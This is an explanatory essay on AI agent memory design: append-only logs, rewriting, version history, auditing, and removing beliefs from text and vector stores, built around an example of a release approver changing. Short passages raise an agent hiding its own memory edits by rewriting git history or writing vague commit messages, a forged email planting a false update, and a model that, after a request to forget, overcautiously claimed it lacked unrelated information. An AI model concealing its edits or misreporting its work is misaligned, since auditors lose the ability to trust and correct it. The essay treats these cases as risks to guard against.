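IDs have to stay the same when the system edits or moves a note. Otherwise, Omar can't combine the results of several searches or confirm later that someone corrected each entry. If each note also has the dates it was created and last edited, his next audit will be shorter because he only has to read what has changed.

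Provenance fields can help a person find notes that a text search would miss. Omar could use the session ID in the sample table to get from "Dana must approve releases" to everything else the agent saved in that session, perhaps including "Check with her before publishing". The table has no field that links a derived note to its sources. If the system added one, Omar could look up every note derived from "Dana must approve releases" and find "Dana decides what ships" without guessing its wording.

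All of this depends on keeping the source text with the embedding, memory vectors or LoRA module. Even then, searching the text stored with a LoRA module would find "Dana must approve releases" but not any generalization about Dana that the model learned during training, because nobody wrote it down.

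## Should an agent append to its memory or rewrite it?

An agent should usually do both. It should append what people tell it to a log that nobody edits, and work from a short summary that it can rewrite when something changes. An agent that only appends can go on following outdated notes, and one that keeps rewriting its notes tends to lose or distort what they contained. Version history lets a person see and undo a rewrite, but often doesn't record why the agent made it.

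### Three designs for the same change

Suppose Omar takes over from Dana on 1 June, but nobody tells the release agent until 5 June. On 3 June it asks Dana to approve version 2.6. In July, an auditor wants to know whether the agent ignored the correction or hadn't received it yet.

With an **append-only log**, the system adds a line and leaves the old ones alone:

```
2 March   Dana must approve releases.
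9 April   Dana decides what ships.
5 June    Omar now approves releases.
```

The auditor can answer the question from the dates, since on 3 June the log contained nothing about Omar. But nothing marks the March and April lines as out of date, so a person or an agent that reads only part of the log could still go to Dana.

With **in-place rewriting**, the new content replaces the old:

```
Omar must approve releases.
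Dana decides what ships.
```

This is shorter, and the agent can't retrieve the old approval rule because it no longer exists. But the auditor sees a note that names Omar and a request that went to Dana, and could wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the note. If the file has a last-modified date of 5 June, the auditor knows that something changed that day, but not what.

**Rewriting under version control** gives the agent the same short text and keeps every earlier version where a person can retrieve it. Software can compare two versions and print the differences, known as a diff:

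```
Date:     5 June
Author:   release-agent
Message:  Update release approver

- Dana must approve releases.
+ Omar must approve releases.
  Dana decides what ships.
```

A minus sign marks a line the agent removed, and a plus sign marks one it added. The auditor can also open the version from 3 June and read what the file contained when the agent contacted Dana.

None of the three designs corrects "Dana decides what ships". The agent didn't change that line, so it has no plus or minus sign beside it in the diff. A reviewer who looks only at changed lines could easily miss it.

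### How real systems handle a change

Letta tracks changes to an agent's memory with git, and the agent or its helper writes a message describing each change. Each background helper works in a separate copy of the memory folder, called a worktree, and then merges its edits back. This lets several helpers write at once, and git records what each one did. If an agent's memory exists only on one computer, so does its history, and the user has to back it up.

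Claude Managed Agents creates an immutable version whenever a memory changes. When an agent makes the change, Anthropic links the version to that agent's session. The versions outlast the memory, so an auditor can still read the Dana note after the agent deletes it. Anthropic may delete versions after 30 days, though it always keeps the most recent ones. A note that changes once a year would probably keep its history, while a file the agent rewrites daily might lose its June versions by August. Companies that need a longer record can export the versions.

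To roll back a memory, a developer copies the old text into a new version. This can also undo good edits made since the old version. If the agent garbles the release file on 20 June and someone restores the version from 1 June, the garbled text disappears, but so does the correction about Omar.

Mem0 has tried both rewriting and appending. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, introduced a system that extracts facts from conversations and consolidates them. As *GASim* (2026) describes it, a language model compared each new fact with similar stored memories and chose one of four actions:

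- ADD saved the fact as a new memory.
- UPDATE changed an existing memory.
- DELETE removed an existing memory.
- NOOP left the store as it was.

According to online notes about the software, also titled *Mem0*, the system retrieves five similar memories for each new fact. When the agent learned about Omar, the model could update the Dana entry only if it was among those five, and the same was true of the derived note.

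In April 2026, Mem0 dropped UPDATE and DELETE from this process. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key information, and that some deleted facts would have been useful later. In its example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and an agent that keeps both facts can work out that "your old neighborhood" means New York. The new system saves every extracted fact as a separate record and relies on search to rank current facts higher. Developers can still delete memories themselves or set them to expire, according to Mem0's guide to the change, *Platform*.

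Mem0's score for questions about updated facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6 on LongMemEval, a test that uses long chat histories. Appending may not be the cause, because the same release also added searches by keyword and by name. On BEAM, a harder test with a million tokens of history, the new system scored 65.0 on updated facts but only 35.7 on resolving contradictions, its lowest score in ten categories. Mem0 gives no BEAM score for the old system, so we can't tell whether it handled contradictions better.

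The new system also saves facts that the agent states and gives them the same weight as facts from users. If the release agent once told a colleague that Dana decides what ships, Mem0 could store that sentence and give it the same weight as the manager's original instruction.

### Zep's validity dates

Zep's graph, which Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Zep*, keeps an outdated fact but marks it as no longer valid. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, explains that the graph tracks two timelines, one for when a fact was true and one for when the system held it as current. For the release agent, the records might look like this:

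| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana approves releases | 2 March | 1 June | 2 March | 5 June |
| Omar approves releases | 1 June | – | 5 June | – |

An auditor can now see from the "true" columns that Omar was the approver on 3 June, and from the "recorded" and "retired" columns that the agent would still have named Dana that day. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a similar database, argues that auditors need the record of what the system treated as true, because a company has to explain a decision by the evidence available when the system made it.

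The dates are only as accurate as the information used to set them. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the program that saves a fact also supplies the date it became true, which is typically the date of the conversation. The system in *ElephantBroker* (2026) marks an old fact as invalid from the moment the new one arrives. Either method could date the handover to 5 June, and the records would then wrongly show that Dana was still the approver on 3 June.

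The software also has to detect that two facts conflict. It might put an end date on "Dana approves releases" but not on "Dana decides what ships".

### Evidence against only appending

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested what happens when a remembered solution stops working. A simulated agent had to choose a tool for each of 160 tasks, in four phases of 40. In one phase, the tool that had worked before began to fail and a different one became correct, without any announcement. The researchers ran the test 50 times with each kind of memory:

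| Memory | Success rate after the reversal |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Append-only | 0.210 |
| Last-write-wins (keeps the newest value for each subject) | 0.210 |
| Reactive forgetting (clears the memory after failures) | 0.796 |
| TEPA (retires notes that new evidence contradicts) | 0.950 |

The append-only agent did worse than an agent with no memory because it kept following the old note. A second test, in which the agent processed real data files, gave almost the same results.

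Last-write-wins is meant to replace old values, but it did no better than appending because it saved only successful experiences in this test. After the reversal, the old tool failed, so the agent had no success to save and the old entry stayed in place. The agent then tried the same tool again. The tie comes from the design of the test, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't show that replacing old facts is useless.

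In another test, the system received the new facts as plain statements. Last-write-wins and TEPA both scored 0.890, and append-only memory scored 0.583. An announcement that Omar has taken over is much closer to this test, so simple replacement should work. The hidden reversal is more like an agent that is never told about Omar and only notices that Dana has stopped answering.

TEPA gives each entry a key, which identifies what the entry is about, and counts the evidence for and against it:

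`score = (support + 1) / (support + conflict + 2)`

It retires an entry if the score falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if fewer than 34% of recent outcomes support it. An entry with ten successes would need 25 failures to fall below 0.3, so the rule about recent outcomes matters more for well-established entries. Retired entries go into an archive that an auditor can read but the agent's ordinary search can't reach.

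These results probably overstate the danger of appending for the release agent. Fixed rules chose the tools in the reversal tests, with no language model involved. A model that receives both the March note and the June note, with their dates, can often tell which is current. The researchers' formula for the risk helps to show what matters:

`extra errors ≥ chance of retrieving the old note × chance of following it`

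If the search returns Dana's note for 80% of releases and the model follows it in a quarter of those cases, a fifth of releases go to the wrong person. Dates make the model less likely to follow the old note when the search returns both notes, but they help much less when it returns only the old one.

Retiring outdated notes depends on assigning the right keys. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's success rate after the reversal fell to 0.777. "Dana must approve releases" and "Omar now approves releases" could share the key "release approver", but a note derived from the first might get a different key and stay active. TEPA also scored lower than append-only memory on questions that required several linked facts (0.040 versus 0.080) and on very long histories (zero versus 0.350). Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower scores to the difficulty of choosing and combining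 the right facts, which retiring old ones doesn't solve.

### Evidence against constant rewriting

A language model that rewrites all of its notes can lose most of them in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports an example from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that updates a set of notes after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday apps. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, or about 90 words, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% the agent achieved without any notes.

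The researchers call this context collapse. This single example doesn't show how often such collapses happen. It would be easy to prevent, because software could reject any rewrite that removes 99% of the text.

The ACE system stores notes as separate items, each with an ID and a count of how often it helped or did harm. A model proposes a few new items at a time, and ordinary code merges them into the collection. A later step removes near-duplicates. An auditor can also follow one item by its ID instead of comparing two versions of a long document.

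Gradual damage is harder to detect. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly turn past experience into general lessons. One test used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. It then went through the set repeatedly, writing lessons from the correct solutions and updating them after each puzzle. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%. (The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the paper's results show that it is the share solved.) When the model wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds.

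The fall from 100% is a little misleading, because the test used only puzzles that the model had already solved. A larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs gives a better idea of the damage. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten.

The researchers then varied what the model could do when it updated its memory:

| How the system updated memory | Accuracy |
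|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never reworded them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Kept records of the solved puzzles and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues call in-place rewriting the most damaging step, but their figures only partly support this. Stopping it raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons as well raised it by another 20. The model seems to have built new mistakes on its old ones even when it couldn't reword the earlier lessons. Deletion helped, which suggests it would be safer to correct the release agent's file by removing the line about Dana and adding one about Omar, without asking a model to rewrite the rest.

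Stronger models didn't avoid the problem. In a further test, coding agents had full control over their own memory for 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined, although Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its score without memory. Each of the seven published memory systems tested, including ACE, Mem0 and Letta, also fell from its peak in at least one setting. So ACE's itemised updates may prevent a sudden collapse but not a slow decline.

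Raw records weren't always best. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with ACE's lessons and at most 70% with any version of the task records. Puzzles and app tasks also differ from the release agent's problem, where the memory is mostly facts about people and procedures. A fact like "Dana must approve releases" leaves less to generalise from, so there may be fewer ways to get it wrong.

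Still, one failure in this study closely resembles the derived note "Dana decides what ships," which lost the limits on Dana's authority. When models merged experiences into lessons, they often dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can similarly omit the exact name, date or identifier that a later action needs, yet still score well on tests of overall recall.

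Separate, readable lessons at least make it possible to fix some of these mistakes. In a simulated online shop, one lesson led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now". The researchers deleted that lesson, and the agent completed more purchases.

### How Anthropic's "dreaming" works

Some companies run consolidation between sessions and call it dreaming. (ChatGPT has a process of the same name, which a later section covers.) Anthropic's *Dreams* describes the version for Managed Agents, which was still a research preview in October 2026, according to the online notes *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*. It works like this:

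1. A developer chooses a memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions. They can add instructions, such as "focus on coding-style preferences".
2. Claude reads the store and the session transcripts, which usually takes from a few minutes to tens of minutes.
3. Claude writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces contradicted entries with the latest value and adds insights from the transcripts.
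4. The developer reviews the new store, then attaches it to future sessions or discards it.

A dream never changes the original store, so a bad one does no harm unless someone uses its output. An auditor can compare the original store with the new one and read a transcript of the dream, which Anthropic archives when the job ends.

If the release agent's store contains notes about both Dana and Omar, the new store should name only Omar as the approver, but it may still contain the derived note. The developer can't reliably fix that by adding an instruction such as "change Dana to Omar", because Anthropic warns that instructions aimed at particular lines generally have no effect. The developer has to edit the new store directly.

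Anthropic suggests that developers archive or delete the old store once they have switched to the new one. Each store has its own version history, so the earlier changes to the Dana note remain with the old store. Archiving that store makes it read-only and keeps those versions available for an audit, whereas deleting it permanently removes them.

Letta's background helpers automatically merge their changes into the agent's existing memory. Git preserves the old text, but the agent may start using the new text before anyone reviews it.

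### What version history can leave out

A complete list of changes is less useful if the descriptions are poor. Letta promises "informative commit messages", but a model writes them, and it could write "Update memory" or describe the change wrongly. Anthropic presents its versions as a record of who changed what and when, which leaves the auditor to work out why.

Large diffs also make changes hard to review. When Letta's clean-up helper reorganises the files, it might change hundreds of lines in one go. Somewhere among them could be this:

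```
- releases.md:  Omar must approve releases.
- releases.md:  Run the full test suite before publishing.
+ process.md:   Run the full test suite, then ask Omar or Dana to approve.
```

The new line restores Dana's authority, but it looks like a tidy combination of the old ones, so a reviewer reading 600 changed lines could easily miss it. If reviewers know what to look for, `git log -S "Dana"` finds commits that changed how often her name appears in a file. It also helps to commit reorganisations separately from changes of fact, so that reviewers know which commits shouldn't alter any meaning.

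Even a clear commit message may not give the true reason for an edit. An agent could write "Omar took over from Dana" because of an announcement by the head of engineering or because of a forged email. In Managed Agents, an auditor can trace a version of the memory to the session that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, memory updates appear among the session's events, so the auditor can look for the message that came just before the change. In a git history, the auditor has only what the agent chose to write, unless the company has also kept the conversation. Neither record proves that a particular message caused the edit, although the order of events is good evidence.

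The agent may also be able to alter the record. Anyone with sufficient access to a Git repository can replace past commits, and Letta's coding agents can run commands on their own memory folders. I know of no case where an agent hid a change this way, but a company that relies on the record should keep a copy the agent can't edit.

### Keeping both a log and a summary

The evidence favours an append-only log of sources with a separate summary for everyday use. In the release example, it would look like this:

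Suppose an agent's memory is a log that nobody edits. In entry #101, dated 2 March, the head of engineering says, "Dana must approve releases." In entry #188, dated 5 June, the head of engineering says, "Omar took over from Dana on 1 June."

SUMMARY (the agent reads and updates this)
Omar approves releases, since 1 June.   Sources: #101, #188
Dana decides what ships.                Source: #101
```

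The agent normally receives only the summary, so the old instruction doesn't compete with the new one. The auditor can check the log to see what people told the agent and when. The source numbers also link the derived note "Dana decides what ships" to entry #101, so when #188 replaces that entry, software can flag the note for a person or a model to check.

Several systems have parts of this design. Zep keeps the original messages or documents that each fact came from, according to its *Context Graph overview*. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes two others, APEX-MEM and TOKI. APEX-MEM only appends, and works out the current value when the agent asks a question. TOKI resolves contradictions in advance and keeps the overridden facts in an audit record.

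The summary should have its own version history, because the log records what the agent learned but not which summary it was using on a given day. Rebuilding the summary from the log now and then is also safer than continually revising the last version. In the study by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, lessons that the model wrote from all the evidence at once held up better than lessons it updated step by step.

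The combination costs more than either part alone. Storing text is cheap, but providers charge for the text a model reads. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) points out that the total cost grows with the square of the number of steps if an agent rereads its whole history at each one. If every session adds 1,000 tokens to the log, an agent that loads the full log each session will have read about 5 million tokens after 100 sessions and 20 million after 200. Loading a summary instead avoids most of this reading, but after 200 sessions, each rebuild of the summary from the full log still means reading 200,000 tokens.

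The source numbers also need checking, because if the model doesn't cite #101 for the derived note, the software won't flag that note when the rule changes. If the agent can search the log as freely as the summary, it may find the old instruction and follow it, so the search should leave out replaced entries or label them clearly.

A permanent log also keeps passwords, private details and false accusations that someone may later need to erase, so a company that promises never to edit the log may have to break that promise.

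## Can one belief be removed from text and vector memory?

A belief can usually be removed from text and vector memory, but only if someone finds every copy of it. A person or program with direct access to the store can delete any entry, but the belief may survive in notes the agent derived from it, in logs and in backups. Asking the agent to forget something in conversation is much less reliable. In a recent test of such requests, no memory system fully carried out more than 1.5% of them.

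### What remains after one deletion

Suppose Omar deletes the note "Dana must approve releases" from the release agent's memory. The belief may still be in several other places:

| Copy | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Derived notes | "Dana decides what ships" | Finding each one, then deleting or rewriting it |
| Index and summary lines | "Releases: Dana approves" | Editing the line, or rebuilding the index from the corrected notes |
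| Conversation log | The original instruction about Dana | Deleting the message or blanking out its text |
| Vector index | The note's embedding | Rebuilding the index without it, or destroying the key that encrypts it |
| Old versions | The release file as it was on 1 June | Deleting or blanking out those versions, or rewriting the history |
| Backups | Last night's copy of the database | Deleting the backup, letting it expire, or destroying its key |
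| Open sessions | A plan to ask Dana about version 2.7 | Ending the session and starting a new one |
| The deletion request | "Forget that Dana approves releases" | Deleting that message too |

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that deleting only the visible entry can leave retrievable traces in places like these.

The copy in the vector index is easy to overlook because searches no longer return it. Many vector stores link similar vectors in a graph so that a search can find the best matches quickly. Removing a vector would break some of those links, so the software often just marks it as deleted. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, deleted 500 of the 5,000 entries in a Chroma database and then read all 500 vectors from the index file on disk. FAISS, a widely used search library, had no delete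 function for this type of index. Weaviate's files grew after a deletion, which suggests that the old vectors remained, though the researchers couldn't extract them.

They then ran vec2text on the deleted vectors of 98 short biographies and recovered about a quarter of the people's names, but most of the other wording was wrong. An attacker would need access to the raw files, so this is a privacy problem if someone steals a disk or a backup. The deleted vectors wouldn't cause the release agent to contact Dana.

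Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found another hidden copy in Mem0. They gave it six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, including a door code. They then searched for memories about those subjects and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files on disk. One reason is that Mem0's delete operation writes the deleted text into a history of changes.

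The model's weights may also hold the same fact. Deleting it from the weights alone isn't enough either. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that persistent memory can restore answers that researchers had removed from a model.

### Correction and deletion

When Omar takes over from Dana, the company needs a correction. The agent has to use the new value whenever it works out whom to ask, but the old one can stay in the log, where it helps explain why the agent contacted Dana on 3 June. Someone who regrets telling an agent their door code needs a deletion, after which nobody should be able to recover the code.

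A system can correct a memory without deleting the old version. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, which keeps every revision of a memory, tags the current one and leaves outdated ones out of ordinary searches. That would work for correcting the approval rule but not for deleting the door code, which would still be in the store.

*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) tested both operations by sending commands directly to four memory stores. A store passed a case if its top ten search results contained the right text and none of the text it should have removed. On 1,000 simple cases, three stores each passed between 88.8% and 99.5%. The fourth, MemPalace, passed none because it cannot delete anything.

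The same three stores passed only 63% to 68% of 385 harder cases. They did worst when one name or identifier appeared in several forms, so a command about "release-manager" might miss a note about the "Release Manager". They also did poorly on sentences that contain two facts. If a note reads "Dana approves releases and wrote the test suite", deleting the whole note to remove one fact also removes the other, so the store needs a way to edit half of it. When Yang had a language model interpret each command before two of the stores carried it out, those two passed about 92% to 93%.

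Yang built one of the tested stores. The test covers only search results, so a store could pass with the old text still on disk. Even so, the scores suggest that deletion commands, when issued, work well in simple cases.

### Asking the agent to forget

Most users tell the agent to forget something, rather than sending commands to a database, and expect it to do so. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested whether agents do, using BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 long conversations with invented users and 135 requests to forget something. Some requests concern a single fact, such as a medical examination. Others cover a whole category ("Don't store any of my financial information"), a period of time, or something the user never stated but the agent could infer. In 21 requests, the user replaces an old fact with a new one.

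A memory system that never stored a fact would seem to have forgotten it, so the researchers made a control version of each conversation, with small talk in place of the request to forget. If a user mentions a degree in applied mathematics and later asks the agent to forget it, the system gets credit only if it can name the subject in the control version but not after the request. The researchers also asked about unrelated facts that the system should have kept, checked that it could still learn similar facts, and tried to extract the deleted fact with five kinds of trick question.

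They tested six memory systems with up to three language models. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6-Luna:

| System | Remembered the fact in the control version | Forgot it on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted trick questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vector store | 75.9% | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.9% |
| LangMem | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Mem0 | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
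| A-MEM | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LightMem | 92.9% | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
| SimpleMem | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |

A system passed a request only if it correctly answered every question about that request and the three questions about unrelated facts from the same conversation. Most systems passed none of the 135 requests, and the best, LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, passed 2 (1.5%).

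This standard is strict. A request about one fact involves about 11 questions, so a system that answered each correctly 90% of the time would pass only about 31% of requests if its mistakes were independent. But the strictness doesn't explain most of the failures, because even on the direct question alone, no memory system forgot more than 41% of what users asked it to forget.

Most often, the request never changed the stored memory. The simple vector store just saved the request as another message. LightMem updates old notes only in a later offline pass, and SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation once and never edits the result. Xie and colleagues describe Mem0 as able to update or delete a fact, but only if its own model selects that action while processing new messages. If they tested a version released after Mem0 dropped those actions in April 2026, the request couldn't have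 removed anything.

LangMem was the only system that could delete notes during a conversation, once Xie and colleagues had turned that feature on, and it sometimes deleted too much. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it removed facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address, and scored 20% for keeping unrelated facts. That score probably exaggerates the damage, because an answer counted only if LangMem also got it right in the control version, where its memory was already poor. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it kept 74% of unrelated facts.

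The researchers also gave the model the whole conversation with no memory system, a setup in which nothing could be deleted. After a request to forget, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash became overcautious. It failed 81 questions about unrelated facts, and answered 66 of them by saying it didn't have the information.

Replacement requests seemed to go much better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. However, the old value was still in memory, and no system scored above 30.5% for resisting trick questions about it. The release agent might therefore answer "Omar" when asked who approves releases, and "yes" when asked whether its records name Dana. Keeping the old value is fine if the company wanted a correction, and could even help an auditor, but it is a failure if a user wanted the agent to forget an old address.

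Simple trick questions were enough. For the systems that forgot least, the most effective questions were usually indirect or asked the system to confirm a guess. An auditor who asks only a direct question, such as "Who approves releases?", could easily conclude that the old belief is gone.

### When other messages imply the deleted fact

Deleting every note that states a secret may not be enough, because other messages can together reveal it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into 15 long simulated conversation histories. For each secret, they marked the messages that state it (the disclosure) and about eight others that support it without stating it.

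In one example, a user wants the agent to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer (CFO). Without the disclosure, a reader can still work this out from four facts, each of which appears in two messages:

| Fact | Messages that show it |
|---|---|
| The company hired Arden Advisory | **1** a contract with Arden; **2** a note that Ravi, the CFO, hired Arden |
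| Nina Shah owns Arden | **3** a company filing; **4** a letter from Nina as its owner |
| Nina is Ravi's wife | **5** plans for a dinner they are hosting; **6** a booking for their anniversary |
| Ravi Shah is the CFO | **2** the note about hiring Arden; **7** a staff list |

Deleting messages 1 and 3 does not remove the secret, because message 2 still shows that the company hired Arden and message 4 still shows who owns it. Deleting messages 5 and 6 works, because the remaining messages no longer connect Nina to Ravi. In general, a secret is gone when the system has deleted the disclosure and at least one message from every combination that implies the secret. Zhang and colleagues call the smallest set of supporting messages that breaks every combination the minimal cut. It has two messages here, three on average and never more than five.

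They measured what remained in two ways. For native recovery, a model answered a question about the secret using whatever the memory system's own search returned. For residual recovery, the same model received all the surviving material that came from the disclosure or the supporting messages. The table gives the results for a simple vector store with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| What the system deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
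|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 100% |
| The disclosure | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| The disclosure and the ten top search results | 22.6% | 60.1% |
| The disclosure and ten messages that a model chose from the top 20 | 10.3% | 44.3% |

Questioning the last version would reveal about a tenth of the secrets, but the store still held enough to reveal more than four times as many. The pattern was similar across five memory designs and four models. Removing the disclosure left residual recovery at 85% to 99%, and deleting ten more messages chosen by a model reduced it to 39% to 76%.

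Ten deletions should have been more than enough, given the size of the minimal cuts. The main obstacle was that the model could choose only from the 20 search results, which contained about half of the supporting messages. In the Arden example, only messages 1 and 3 made the top 20. The staff list ranked 141st because it shares almost no wording with a request about who owns a firm.

Searching more widely helped more than deleting more. In a smaller test with the same store and model, 52% of secrets were still recoverable when the model chose ten messages to delete from 20 search results, and deleting all 20 left 51% recoverable. Choosing ten from 60 results left 40% recoverable, and the model also deleted fewer irrelevant messages.

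Residual recovery is a demanding measure because the model receives the relevant messages without the thousands of others around them. The researchers also designed every secret so that other messages would reveal it. The results don't show how many real secrets could be inferred from other messages, or how often an intruder would infer one.

The same thing could undo a correction to the release agent's memory. Its log might contain "Dana signed off on 2.4" and "Still waiting for Dana before we publish 2.5". Neither message states a rule, but a later consolidation pass could again infer from them that Dana approves releases.

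### Following derived notes back to their source

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tests what survives in notes derived from a deleted message. It compares pairs of agents. For one agent, the software stored a message containing an invented code, built a summary from the stored messages, and then deleted the original message. For the other, it followed the same steps with a harmless message instead. If only the first agent could give the code, the code must have come from the deleted message.

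When asked directly, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the exact code in 68% of 200 cases on one test set and 64% of 200 on another. The code was still in each "summary" because the software made summaries by joining the messages word for word. The model recovered no codes when the memory had no summary, and agents that had never received the codes gave none of them.

In a second experiment, the researchers stored the three parts of each code separately, with a rule for combining them, so that the full code appeared nowhere in memory. Three small models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out one part, the models never gave the full code but often revealed the other two parts. A search for the exact text of a deleted secret would have found nothing in either setup.

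Provenance records, which list the messages used in each summary, solved the problem in these tests. The software deleted every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining messages, after which the models recovered no codes. The source numbers in the release agent's summary, such as #101 for the original instruction about Dana, would allow the same repair, but only if they listed every source, as the records in these tests did.

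Saleh and colleagues also tried a filter to stop the agent from saving a deleted code again. It blocked the new copy but did not affect information already in memory.

In one of their setups, Mistral's official recovery rate was zero even though 77 of its 104 replies contained the code, because the scoring program was set up for a different answer format. An auditor should therefore read the replies themselves before accepting that a deletion has worked.

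### Destroying the keys to derived notes

Ameur and colleagues designed a system called Linera that doesn't have to find the derived notes at all. It encrypts every memory, so nobody can read one without its key. It calculates the key for a derived memory from the keys of its sources:

`key("Dana decides what ships") = mix(key(#101), the note's own secret value)`

Linera forgets entry #101 by changing its master key so that it can no longer calculate the key for that entry. It also can't calculate the keys for "Dana decides what ships" or anything the agent later derived from that note. Backup copies become unreadable too, even if someone steals them along with the current master key.

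This works only if Linera tracks the sources of each memory. It counts everything in the model's context window when the model wrote the memory as a source. That is safer than relying on the model to name its sources, but it includes many messages that had no influence on the memory.

To test the method, Ameur and colleagues planted secrets in simulated conversations and had language models write memories from them. They then deleted the original messages and checked what an attacker could recover with access to every file and the current keys:

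| Method | Secrets leaked, fully or in part: 1.5-billion-weight model | 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 of 35 | 70 of 71 |
| A separate key for each memory | 22 of 35 | 67 of 71 |
| Linera | 0 of 35 | 0 of 71 |

Separate keys protected the deleted message but not the copies that the model had written into other memories.

Linera's drawback is how much else it erases. With the smaller model and a typical design, which summarises whole sessions and consults earlier memories, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 74.8% of the derived memories. A simple formula gives roughly the chance that a memory survives:

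`chance of survival = (1 − share of messages forgotten)^(number of source messages)`

If the system forgets 1% of messages, a memory built from 100 messages has about a 37% chance of surviving, while one built from four has a 96% chance. Ameur and colleagues therefore tried writing each memory from only four messages, without consulting earlier memories. With the larger model, this cut the share of derived memories lost from 73.0% to 3.8%.

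The system can also write new memories from the messages that remain. With the larger model and whole-session summaries, forgetting 1% of messages lowered the question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting the lost memories brought it back to 27.9. Rewriting takes extra model calls, and someone who had checked the old memories would have to check the new ones.

For the release agent, forgetting the original instruction could also erase "Dana wrote the test suite" if the instruction was in the context window when the agent wrote that note. Linera makes more sense for a leaked password than for a change of approver. It also can't help when another message contains the same information, which is the problem MemCut measures. Since the stored text is encrypted, an auditor needs working software and keys to read it.

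The company must also destroy the old keys properly. Chakraborttii and colleagues, who propose a simpler form of key destruction for vector stores, warn that an ordinary delete command in SQLite can leave a key recoverable in unused disk space.

### When the history has to go too

Permanent logs and version histories preserve old values, so they conflict with any promise to erase one. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". According to Chakraborttii and colleagues, official guidance requires that erasure be irreversible, so hiding a record from search results isn't enough.

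One compromise is redaction, which removes the text of an old entry but keeps the record that it existed:

```
#101   2 March   head of engineering   [text erased 12 July]
#188   5 June    head of engineering   Omar took over from Dana on 1 June.
```

The numbers still link derived notes to their sources. Lin and colleagues point out that such links don't require anyone to keep the deleted text. But the second entry still implies that Dana used to approve releases, so complete erasure would mean changing it too. An auditor who later asks why the agent contacted Dana on 3 June would then have no evidence of the old rule. The company has to choose between complete erasure and keeping the history, and for an ordinary work fact like this one it should normally keep the history.

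Erasing text from a git history is more disruptive. Each version's ID depends on its contents and on the previous version's ID, so removing a sentence from an old version means replacing that version and every later one, and the replacements have new IDs. Other copies of the repository still contain the old text, and audit records may refer to IDs that are not in the new history. Commit messages also need checking, because a message such as "Remove note that Dana approves releases" still contains the belief.

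Rollback can also undo an erasure. If a company deletes a door code at a user's request in July and then restores a backup from June, the code comes back. Lin and colleagues argue that deletions made since the backup must still apply to any restored memory. The company could keep a list of erased entries by ID, without their text, and delete those entries again after every restore.

### Editing the files by hand

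None of these studies tested how well a person can remove a belief by editing memory files with a text editor. Xie and colleagues deliberately excluded this because they wanted to know whether a system could act on a request by itself. In the other studies, programs made the deletions. The 1.5% pass rate therefore shows how poorly agents handle requests to forget, but Omar can infer little from it about how well he could remove a belief himself.

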